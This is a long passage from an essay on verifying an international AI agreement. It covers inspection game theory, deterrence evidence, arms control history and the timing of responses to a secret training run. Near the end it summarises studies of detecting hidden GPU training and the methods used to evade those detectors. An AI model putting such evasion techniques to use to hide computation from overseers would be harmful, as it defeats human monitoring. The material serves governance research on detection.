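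The simplest case has two periods and one inspection, and can be solved by working backwards. In the last period, a verifier that still has its inspection will use it, so the prover complies. If the inspection has already been used, the prover cheats freely. Suppose the verifier inspects in the first period with probability p, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from cheating, G. A prover that cheats in the first period can expect (1 − p)G − pG. A prover that waits can expect pG, because it will cheat in the second period if the inspection has been used. The verifier does best by setting p to one third, which makes both equal to G/3, because any other value would let the prover expect to gain more.

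Longer games are solved the same way, working backwards from the last period. With six inspections over twelve months, von Stengel's formulas give a 41 per cent chance of an inspection in the first month. If the prover couldn't observe inspections, the verifier could choose six months at random, giving each month a 50 per cent chance, which is exactly the threshold when gain and loss are equal. Because the prover can count the inspections already used, the verifier has to save some for later, and the prover can expect to gain about 18 per cent of G. Its expected gain rises to 55 per cent of G with three inspections and 85 per cent with one.

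The prover in Dresher's game always has something to gain when there are fewer inspections than periods, because it can wait for the inspections to run out. In 1963, Arthur Dean objected to a small inspection quota out of the same worry.

### Why the verifier should announce its strategy

Both sides of an arms control treaty would usually prefer compliance to a violation that the verifier catches, so Dresher's assumption that whatever one side loses the other wins is wrong for such treaties. A small game illustrates the consequences. The verifier decides whether to inspect and the prover decides whether to cheat, and neither knows the other's choice. The verifier loses 1 if it inspects, 10 if it misses a violation, and 5 if it catches one, including the 1 for the inspection. The prover gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 4 if an inspection catches it.

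| Verifier's result, prover's result | Prover complies | Prover cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects | −1, 0 | −5, −4 |
| Verifier does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the prover always complied, the verifier would stop inspecting to save money. The prover would then start cheating, the verifier would start inspecting again, and the prover would go back to complying. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, both choose at random.

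The verifier has to inspect just often enough to make the prover indifferent between cheating and complying. If it inspects with probability p, the prover gains (1 − p) − 4p on average by cheating, which is zero when p is 20 per cent, the threshold from the basic condition. If the prover cheats with probability q, the verifier loses 1 + 4q on average when it inspects and 10q when it doesn't. The prover has to make these losses equal, which happens when q is one sixth. So the prover cheats about 17 per cent of the time, and the verifier loses 1.67 on average.

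A harsher penalty does not reduce cheating in this equilibrium. If the prover would lose 9 instead of 4, the verifier needs to inspect only 10 per cent of the time. The prover still cheats one time in six, because that rate depends only on the verifier's payoffs.

If the verifier announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of the time, and the prover believes it, cheating would lose the prover 0.05 on average, so the prover complies. The verifier's only losses then come from inspecting, and its average loss falls from 1.67 to 0.21. The verifier announces only the probability, so the prover still doesn't know when the inspectors will come.

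Michael Maschler found this advantage in 1966, in a version of Dresher's game where the verifier publicly commits to a random schedule. According to von Stengel, the verifier uses the same probabilities as before, but the prover now complies as long as any inspections remain. In the game with two periods and one inspection, if the verifier considers a caught violation half as bad as a missed one, the prover cheats at some point with a probability of 78 per cent when there is no public commitment. With the commitment, it cheats only if the verifier has used its inspection in the first period, which happens a third of the time.

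Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, compared the two situations when inspections can miss violations. If the two sides choose simultaneously, there are three possible equilibria, and the prover is not certain to comply in any of them. If the verifier announces its strategy and can credibly commit to it, it can deter cheating completely, and in general neither side is worse off. But this works only if an inspection is likely enough to find a violation. In the small game above, inspections that recognised only 15 per cent of violations would never deter the prover, even if the verifier inspected every time. If they recognised half, the verifier would have to inspect slightly more than 40 per cent of the time.

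In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat an inspection as a statistical test in which the other side may have faked the data. They find that inspections naturally suit a model in which the verifier leads by announcing a strategy. Von Stengel explains that a government can't openly announce that it will break a treaty, so only the inspector can lead.

The weak point is whether the verifier can credibly commit to inspecting. Once the prover complies, every inspection looks like a waste of money, and a verifier that is free to cut back will be tempted to do so. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomising device to decide when they happen. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that the IAEA already has something similar, since governments agree on the frequency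 of its inspections and provide the budget in advance. An AI agreement could do the same for visits to data centres, but it would be much harder to commit intelligence agencies to a fixed rate of searching for hidden data centres, or to prove to the other side that they were keeping to it.

### Leaders, odds and payoffs

Deterrence depends on how likely a leader thinks detection is. With L = 4G, a leader who thinks the chance is 10 per cent will cheat even if it is really 30 per cent, and one who thinks it is 30 per cent will comply even if it is really 10 per cent. Baker assumes that states will recognise a weak verification system as weak, because experts examine important systems closely. This seems reasonable for inspections whose rules are written into a treaty. It is less convincing for national intelligence, because governments hide what their satellites and spies can do, and a secret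 capability that might catch a cheat can't deter one who doesn't suspect it exists.

Some governments cheat even when they are likely to be caught. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) examines four cases in which violations lasted for years: Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. The radar was too big to hide from satellites for long, so Soviet leaders can hardly have relied on escaping detection. They may have expected to explain it away or to face only minor consequences. Because all four cases were chosen for involving cheating, they cannot show how many governments were deterred.

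The record of successful verification is also hard to interpret. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations and detected all of them. Successful deterrence could explain this record, but so could the states concerned having little wish to cheat. The record also leaves out any violation that nobody found.

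Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divides possible treaty partners into compliers, violators and "deterrables", who will comply only if the risk of detection is high enough. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its partner is a complier, a 30 per cent chance that it is a deterrable who will comply if the risk of detection is at least 20 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is a violator. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 25 per cent cuts the probability of cheating from 40 per cent to 10. Raising it further, to 90 per cent, would not deter a violator, but it would reduce the probability of undetected cheating from 7.5 per cent to 1. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm an undetected violation would do.

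A detected violation may go unpunished. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. If other states punish only half of the violations they detect, and a violator that escapes punishment keeps its gain, then a 20 per cent chance of detection that would have been enough to deter cheating must rise to 40 per cent.

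The most basic difficulty is that nobody can measure G and L for an AI agreement. On Munich's trains and buses, both are known, because the fare (G) and the fine (L) are printed on the notices. Avenhaus calculates that inspectors there should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures roughly fit. The model also implies that fines should cover the full cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suspects that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that the payoffs in many other inspection problems "can be estimated only very roughly or not at all".

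Avenhaus and Krieger also describe a dispute at the IAEA over whether one detection probability could be used for every country. For a single state, choosing a detection probability amounts to assuming what that state stands to gain and lose. A single probability no longer works for several states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said the officials who tried to use one anyway were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

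The formula still shows what a government has to believe to be satisfied with a given system. Negotiators who accept a one in three chance of detection assume that the other side would lose at least twice as much from discovery as it would gain from success. Politicians can argue about that assumption without knowing how the sensors work. If the gain could be enormous, as some people expect from advanced AI, it may be impossible to make the loss large enough.

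### Certainty and severity in research on crime

In the formula, a higher chance of detection and a harsher penalty can substitute for each other, so a 2 per cent chance of detection deters as well as a 20 per cent chance if the penalty is 49 times the gain instead of four times. Research on crime gives reason to doubt this. In *Deterrence*, a review of the evidence, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) also reads the literature as showing that the likelihood of punishment matters most, followed by its speed and then its severity. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have studied much less.

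The evidence on severity comes mostly from long prison sentences. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Offending in Florida also did not fall noticeably at age 18, when young people begin to face the harsher adult courts.

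Studies of policing find clearer effects. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply.

Punishment still matters in Nagin's account, but it need not be extreme. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the threat of a short but almost certain spell in prison persuaded many people to pay. Nagin also points out that the certainty of punishment is the product of the probabilities of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence, and that almost all the evidence is about arrest.

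The comparison with states becomes difficult here. Someone who is arrested faces courts that already exist, and may lose a job or the respect of friends before any trial. When a government's violation is discovered, other governments have to decide what to do and may prefer to do nothing. Treaty negotiators therefore can't assume that consequences will follow detection, as researchers studying policing more or less can.

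The weak effect of severity may not carry over to treaties either. Nagin thinks that adding years to an already long sentence achieves little, while adding to a short one can make a real difference. The penalties for breaking arms control treaties have often been mild, so harsher ones could deter more. Governments also have advisers and intelligence reports, which might make them better than burglars at calculating the odds of being caught. But they rarely decide whether to cheat, so they have far fewer cases to learn from than a burglar, who can learn from experience and from other burglars.

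Policing also prevents some crime directly. Nagin believes that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence makes a potential offender give up on an opportunity. Inspectors stationed permanently at a data centre, or monitoring devices attached to its chips, could have a similar effect at declared sites, but not at a site that nobody has found. A secret training run is more like fraud than street robbery, because it is planned in advance and carried out in private. Fraud changed much less than robbery when the Danish police disappeared in 1944.

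## Detecting a violation in time and responding to it

A government fears discovery only if it expects a response, as Iklé argued in 1960. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect secret nuclear tests, but Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted officials also to study how a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

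Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé thought that penalties for a violation had to include a military response. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political penalties might restrain a cautious government but would do less to restrain an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect other policies it cared about more.

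The mildest military response is to restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty. Iklé considered this a weak deterrent, since the violator gains if it succeeds and is no worse off than before the treaty if it fails. He thought that to deter a determined cheat, the injured country had to arm more heavily than it would have done without a treaty. Its own citizens would then face higher defence spending and a more dangerous arms race, so he was pessimistic about whether governments would do it.

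Under the deterrence condition from the previous section, p > G/(G + L), a harsher response lowers the probability of detection the verifier needs. If the response only restores the situation without a treaty, the violator's loss, L, is whatever the treaty was worth to it. If that is a tenth of the gain from cheating, G, the verifier needs about a 91 per cent chance of detection. If a harsher response makes the loss twice the gain, about 33 per cent is enough.

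### The timing condition

The response also has to come before the violator has got what it wanted. In other words:

time to detect + time to decide + time to respond < time for the violation to pay off

The time to decide includes confirming the evidence, consulting allies and choosing what to do. The time to respond runs until the response takes effect. A violation succeeds when the other side can no longer take away the benefit.

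The verifier's deadline for detecting a violation is the date the cheat would gain from it, minus the time needed to decide and respond. The detection probability that matters for deterrence is the chance of detection before that deadline. If the verifier finds the violation later, the cheat keeps its gain, and only a penalty larger than the gain would have deterred it. The IAEA's timeliness goals roughly match the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into bomb parts, so they leave almost no time for governments to decide or respond.

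*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) models inspection as a game with a deadline for detection. The inspector makes a fixed number of visits during a set period, and the inspected side cheats at most once. Detection counts only if it comes within a "critical time" after the violation starts. Inspections can miss a violation or raise a false alarm, which harms both sides. The paper gives the conditions under which an inspection strategy can deter cheating, both when the inspected side can learn from earlier visits and when it can't.

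Whether an inspector detects a violation in time depends partly on the schedule of visits. Suppose the critical time is one month and the inspector makes four visits a year. If the visits are evenly spaced, a government can start cheating the day after one visit and finish long before the next. If the inspector picks the four dates at random, there is about a 29 per cent chance that at least one falls in any given month, which is enough to deter a government whose loss from discovery is four times its gain from cheating. With 12 visits a year, even spacing works better, because one visit always falls within the month, while 12 random dates would leave a given month uncovered 35 per cent of the time. But a government that can predict the visits also knows when to hide the evidence.

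### Germany, Iraq and North Korea

Of the four cases of long-running violations in the National Institute for Public Policy study, only the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended in peaceful compliance. In the remaining three, other governments knew about at least some of the violations years before the case ended.

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and let Allied inspectors go anywhere in Germany. In December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany was rebuilding its general staff, training volunteers and keeping too much military equipment. Britain and France could have threatened to occupy German territory, as they had in 1920 and 1921, when Germany gave in to many of their demands. Instead, after signing a security pact with Germany in 1925, they withdrew troops from the northern Rhineland, and in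 early 1927 they disbanded the inspectorate with most of the complaints unresolved. The League of Nations took over the job and, in the institute's words, "did precisely nothing".

In March 1935 Hitler openly rejected the limits and announced an army of 500,000. The Allies protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France seemed ready to use force if Britain joined in, but Britain referred the matter to the League. The Hudson Institute's *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up* notes that no party to the treaty took enforcement action.

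The inspectors had reported more than 11 years earlier, so late detection was not the problem. Britain thought the treaty too harsh and worried more about communism and French power than about Germany. France was stricter at first but felt unable to act alone. Most of the early violations also looked minor, although together they laid the foundations for Hitler's army. By 1936 France was overestimating German strength, and historians now think French or British troops would have succeeded quickly.

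In Iraq, inspectors detected part of the violation within months. After losing the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had to declare its chemical, biological, nuclear and long-range missile programmes and destroy them under UN supervision. In April it denied having any biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June inspectors photographed trucks loaded with uranium enrichment equipment, and Iraqi guards then fired into the air. The biological programme stayed hidden for much longer. Iraq did not provide documents showing that it had produced biological weapons until after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August 1995.

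The Security Council responded by keeping the economic sanctions it had imposed in 1990, which cut Iraq's imports from $7.6 billion that year to about $1 billion a year. But its members disagreed about what Iraq had to do to end them. The United States and Britain wanted complete disarmament first, while France and Russia, which had business interests in Iraq, wanted to lift sanctions in stages. Charles Duelfer, the inspectorate's deputy head, called this ambiguity "the fatal flaw". Saddam complained as early as August 1991 that he had given up his weapons and received nothing in return. By 2000 imports had risen to $13.7 billion, partly because of corruption in a programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food.

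Military force came much faster in December 1998, when the United States and Britain began a 70-hour bombing campaign the day after the inspectorate reported new obstruction. The bombing damaged Iraq's missile programme, but the inspectors had to leave and did not return for almost four years. Saddam readmitted them in November 2002, when he faced invasion. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had destroyed most of its forbidden weapons in 1991, secretly, without the supervision that would have proved it. Iraq had clearly violated its obligations by lying and obstructing inspectors, but the invasion, the most drastic response, came about 12 years after Iraq had destroyed most of the weapons.

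North Korea waited longest to gain from its violation. In 1992 it declared just 90 grams of plutonium to the IAEA. Inspectors reported discrepancies that September, and the following February the agency demanded to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States considered military action in 1994 but feared hundreds of thousands of casualties, and few allies supported even sanctions. The United States instead promised fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium facilities.

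Roberts reported in 2001 that the chief American negotiator thought sanctions had been instrumental in influencing North Korea's leaders. In 2002 North Korea admitted privately that it had a secret uranium enrichment programme. The United States and its partners suspended their oil deliveries, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until July 2006. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test that October, 14 years after inspectors had noticed the discrepancies. China, which accounted for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's trade, feared that the regime would collapse and helped it withstand the sanctions.

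The institute regards the 1994 agreement as a failure. That seems a little harsh, because the agreement froze North Korea's declared facilities for eight years and probably delayed its acquisition of nuclear weapons. But the other governments did not use the extra time to find a stronger response. Once North Korea had nuclear weapons, an attack that had looked too risky in 1994 looked potentially catastrophic.

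### Why governments hesitate

The institute's main explanation is that the violator usually cared more about cheating than the others cared about stopping it. Roberts adds that in a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. An AI agreement between only the United States and China would avoid this problem, but each would have to bear most of the burden of punishing the other.

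Governments may also ignore violations to save the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations for this reason. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution*, from the other side of the debate, makes the related complaint that policymakers tend to turn to other things once a treaty is in force and assume that someone else will deal with any problems.

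The institute's 2018 study recommends identifying likely violations and choosing responses before signing an agreement. This would shorten the time needed to decide how to respond to a violation. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further with "snap-back" sanctions, meant to return if Iran broke its commitments. An automatic response is faster still, but it is dangerous if the evidence is ambiguous.

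### A three-month training run

Suppose a government secretly starts a prohibited 90-day training run. The other side needs 21 days to confirm what it has found and choose a response, and the response takes another 14 days to stop the run. The verifier therefore has to detect the run by day 55 to stop it before it finishes. These figures are assumptions, and 21 days is optimistic. In North Korea's case, five months passed between the discovery of the discrepancies and the formal demand for inspections.

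The table assumes that the cheat begins just after an inspection, that inspectors recognise the run on their next visit, and that continuous monitoring takes two days to raise an alarm.

| Monitoring | Day of detection | Day the response takes effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 2 | 37 | 53 days before the run ends |
| Monthly | 30 | 65 | 25 days before the run ends |
| Quarterly | 91 | 126 | 36 days after the run should have ended |

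Quarterly visits on fixed dates therefore cannot stop this run. If the verifier instead visited at random, with a one in 91 chance each day, it would have a 46 per cent chance of visiting by day 55. That might deter the government from cheating, but the verifier would still arrive too late more than half the time.

Monthly visits give inspectors only one chance to detect a hidden run before the deadline, because the second visit comes on day 60. If they recognise such a run half the time, their chance of detecting it in time is 50 per cent. Continuous monitoring provides a chance every day. A sensor with a 5 per cent daily chance of detecting the run would have a 94 per cent chance of detecting it by day 55, or less if the same method of concealment worked every day.

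A slow decision can cancel out the benefit of frequent visits. If the government takes 60 days to decide instead of 21, the deadline for detection moves from day 55 to day 16, and only continuous monitoring would detect the violation in time. The violator can also shorten the run. With three times as many chips and no loss of efficiency, the same training takes 30 days. Deciding and responding would take 35 days, so the verifier would have to notice the cluster before training began.

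The payoff date is uncertain. Developers save copies of a model during training, and one of these may be useful before training ends. But a government might also need months after training to test the model and start using it. If that took another 90 days, even quarterly visits would leave 54 days to spare, though only for a response that would still work once the model was finished.

### Why a finished model is harder to deal with than a missile

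Inspectors who find a forbidden missile can watch its owner destroy it. By 1999 the UN inspectorate had overseen the destruction of all but two of Iraq's 819 Scud missiles. But a trained model is a file, and Barnett knows of no way to prove that every copy is gone. Making another copy requires no factory, so the verifier can't check the number of copies against production records, as it might with missiles.

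Iraq also shows how hard it is to remove knowledge. Saddam kept technical documents, some of them at a chicken farm near Baghdad, so that he could restart the weapons programmes after sanctions ended. Engineers who have trained a model still know which methods worked even after they delete it, so a later training run could be cheaper and faster.

A model also doesn't need the bases and crews that Nitze expected to reveal hidden missiles. Late detection still has some value, because using a model at scale takes many chips. The other government can try to restrict such use, prepare its defences and watch for another training run. But it can't restore the earlier situation by confiscating the model, so it may have to accept that its rival has one.

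### What a government could threaten

A threat is credible if the violator believes the other side would still want to carry it out after a violation. For an AI agreement, the most credible threat is probably to match the breach by resuming training. A government that signed the agreement to avoid falling behind would want to resume training. But if it starts a 90-day run only after discovering its rival has finished one, it stays behind for at least three months. It could keep chips and staff ready to shorten the delay, although its rival might see this as preparation for cheating. The threat is much less credible if the government signed because it feared the technology itself, since matching the breach would add to the danger.

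Leaving the agreement also removes any restraint it still provides. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Acton, 2014) argued that Washington had better options than retaliating by leaving that treaty or others. The Obama administration considered economic and military responses in 2015 but took no public action, according to the National Institute for Public Policy's study.

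Sanctions can hurt, as they did in Iraq, but they work slowly and need support from other countries. They would also be expensive for a government that traded heavily with the violator. A threat to impose them over a single hidden training run might therefore seem like a bluff, especially if companies on both sides were lobbying to keep trade going.

Export controls on chips or manufacturing equipment are more closely related to the violation. They make later runs harder, but the current run can continue on chips the violator already has. They also have little effect on a country that can make its own, and a government that already restricts exports has less left to threaten.

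Daley's proposal to suspend access to each other's markets would give governments a reason to comply. Two governments could also share research or computing facilities, and either could withdraw such benefits quickly without other countries' agreement. This works only if the violator values the benefits more than a lead in AI, and the benefits can be withdrawn only once. North Korea expelled its inspectors after its oil shipments stopped, so the other governments lost both their leverage and their monitoring. Suspending benefits in stages would leave the violator with something to lose. Iraq's experience suggests that the agreement should also specify what the violator has to do to get them back.

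### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some proposals rely on force. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, this approach assumes that governments can detect dangerous progress early enough to stop it, and that stopping it will prevent AI that is smarter than humans.

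Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a version in which the threat comes from rival states. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state aggressively attempts to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state should hold back because it expects this response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubted that the plan would produce the stability its supporters wanted.

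Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September reply to critics, that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. Capable states would therefore probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone designed a policy around it, and they proposed adding stabilising measures to turn this impulse into deterrence. Their argument makes the proposal more plausible as a prediction, but a government that wants to stop a rival may not be able to do so in time, or without starting a war.

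Sabotage could satisfy the timing condition when sanctions would not, because a cyberattack or an airstrike might stop a training run within hours. The attacker would still have to know where the run is and decide that it is dangerous enough to justify an attack. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, but the target was a single known site in a country without nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack North Korea in 1994, even though North Korea had not yet tested a bomb. An attack on China or the United States would risk nuclear war, so a leader might reasonably doubt that the other side would attack over one training run.

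Even a successful attack might not end the run. If the violator had saved a copy of the model elsewhere on day 60 and had enough spare chips, it would need only 30 more days to finish.

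## False alarms and ambiguous evidence

Any detector sensitive enough to catch violations will sometimes flag compliant behaviour too, so negotiators who choose a detection probability are also choosing a false alarm rate. A government that sanctions or sabotages its rival over a training run that never happened loses the benefits of the agreement, and the rival learns that complying offers no protection.

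### Choosing a cut-off

A detector usually produces a score, such as how closely a chip's power use resembles that of training, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to raise an alarm. Lowering this cut-off catches more violations but also flags more innocent parties. Suppose honest sites average 0, violators average 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

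| Cut-off | False alarm rate | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 98% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 91% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 46% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of violations caught against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off. A worthless detector produces a diagonal line, because it flags violators and compliant parties equally often. The verifier can move along its curve by changing the cut-off, but it needs better sensors or more data to get a better curve.

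Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The detector in the table has an AUC of 0.98 but still misses more than half of violations if the verifier can tolerate only one false alarm in 1,000 checks.

The best cut-off for investigating depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as investigating an innocent site, the verifier should investigate whenever the probability of a violation is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) describe a program that estimates the probability that a chip is training a model. They expect a regulator looking for secret training to set a low cut-off and accept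 more false alarms, and a cloud company to set a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites are violating an agreement, and a test flags 90 per cent of violators and 5 per cent of honest sites. It would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones (5 per cent of 980), so only about 27 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The share of alarms that are false rises as deterrence improves, because there are fewer violators to detect. If only two sites were in violation, about 3.5 per cent of alarms would be correct.

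False alarms add up when checks are repeated. If inspectors check 200 data centres every month and the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, they will have about 24 false alarms a year (200 × 12 × 0.01). If each takes 21 days to resolve, they will usually have one or two open cases against innocent operators. To reduce this to one false alarm a year, they would need a rate of about 0.04 per cent.

An alarm that is right 27 per cent of the time is still useful because inspectors can look closely at 67 sites instead of 1,000, but it would be a poor reason to impose sanctions.

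### What happens to deterrence

The basic deterrence condition, p > G/(G + L), assumes that the verifier never accuses a government that has complied. Suppose instead that an honest government faces the penalty L with probability a. Complying now brings it −aL on average, so cheating does not pay if

(1 − p)G − pL < −aL

which means

p > (G + aL) / (G + L)

With L = 4G and a = 5 per cent, the threshold rises from 20 to 24 per cent. Because false alarms raise the threshold, a more sensitive detector can deter less. A verifier that punishes 25 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest governments just about deters cheating. If it lowers the cut-off and punishes 30 per cent of cheats and 15 per cent of honest governments, the threshold rises to 32 per cent, so cheating pays even though the verifier catches more of it.

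A harsher penalty can't fully make up for this. As L grows, the threshold falls towards a but never below it, so a cheat must always be more likely to be punished than an honest government. An honest government might also leave the agreement if the expected harm from false accusations exceeds the agreement's value to it.

These calculations concern false punishments. If an alarm leads only to an investigation that clears the innocent, it does much less harm.

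### Yellow rain, Soviet test yields and the Vela flash

During the Cold War, officials often had to judge evidence that further investigation could not settle. In *Technology and politics*, another chapter of his 1985 book, Krass lists six kinds of alleged violation. The last is when poor or misread information suggests a violation that never happened. He gives as likely examples the American charges about "yellow rain" and the accusations the United States and the Soviet Union made against each other over the size of nuclear tests.

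In September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies in South-East Asia had used mycotoxins, poisons made by fungi. Hmong refugees from Laos had described illness and death after aircraft released a yellow substance, and an American laboratory had found the toxins on vegetation from Cambodia. But British and US Army laboratories did not confirm the finding. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and other scientists found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and argued that they were bee droppings. United Nations investigators could not reach a firm conclusion.

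The United States has never withdrawn the charge, and some researchers still think that chemical attacks of some kind took place. The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots but not necessarily for everything the refugees described. The affair made later American accusations less credible. It also left a serious charge of violating the 1972 ban on biological weapons unresolved after more than four decades. The ban had no inspectors who could have examined the evidence early on.

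The dispute over test yields was easier to resolve. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the magnitude of the seismic waves. They had based that conversion mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, transmits them better. If a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to the magnitude and the difference in geology adds another 0.35, a legal test of 150 kilotons looks like one of about 440 kilotons.

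The charge appeared in President Reagan's 1984 report on Soviet violations and stood until 1990. The treaty offered a partial remedy. Krass notes that each side was to supply detailed data on two tests at each site so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. For years American officials cited a suspected violation as a reason for distrust without having the data that could have tested it. In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites. A seismic event near Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya set off another such argument in 1997.

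The Vela case may have been the opposite error. On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the far southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a brief flash and then a longer one, because the shock wave briefly hides the fireball. But the satellite's two light sensors gave inconsistent readings, and aircraft found no radioactive debris. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the signal was probably not an explosion, and might have been sunlight reflected from debris after a small meteoroid hit the satellite. Some government scientists disagreed, citing underwater sounds recorded at the time.

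Later studies of those sounds, and of radioactive iodine found in Australian sheep, have strengthened the case that it was a nuclear test. Many analysts suspect Israel, possibly with South African help. The American government has never published a firm finding. If it was a test, it broke the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere, but no country faced a penalty.

Krass argues that governments treat weak evidence differently because of how their intelligence staff filter it. Junior analysts pass on almost everything, because missing a signal could ruin them. More senior staff then tend to keep the reports that fit their leaders' beliefs. He argues that they removed ambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance in the 1970s, but put the worst interpretation on it under Reagan. In effect, political leaders had changed the cut-off for raising an alarm, although the sensors were the same. If an AI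 agreement published its cut-off, such a change would be easier to notice, at least for alarms from shared instruments.

### Measured error rates for AI monitoring

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify what chips were doing from their power use if a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the verifier. Researchers have since measured how difficult it is. To train on a piece of text, a chip has to run the model, work backwards to calculate how to improve it, and update its parameters. Using a finished model involves only the first step, so training takes roughly three times as much computation for the same text and follows a different pattern over time.

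Rahman and Tajdari recorded the power, temperature, memory use and other built-in readings of nine models of graphics chip (GPU) during 1,404 runs of training, ordinary use of AI models and non-AI work. They then played both evader and inspector for five rounds, inventing ways to disguise training and then retraining their detector on the results. In the last round, the evader could study the detector's inner workings. One method was to run a copy of the detector and pause training whenever the copy became more likely to flag it. Such methods escaped the previous round's detector up to 94 per cent of the time. After the detector was retrained on examples of a method, it caught that method every time. The study assumes that secure hardware stops the operator from forging the readings.

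Using the verifier's own sensor removes the need for that assumption. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They also tried four ways of hiding training. The most successful was to train only a small add-on to the model, in short bursts between long stretches of ordinary use. The detector caught this between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule to add no false alarms on their original recordings, but it added some on recordings they had held back for testing.

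Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe on one chip but gave the detector no examples of training. The detector learned what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else, so an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't show that anyone broke the rules. Five methods of disguise failed to evade the detector, although none was designed specifically to defeat it.

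Meters on individual chips would be intrusive, so in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single power meter for a whole data centre. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The detector follows this rhythm in the meter's readings, even if the rhythm drifts. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work between updates worked.

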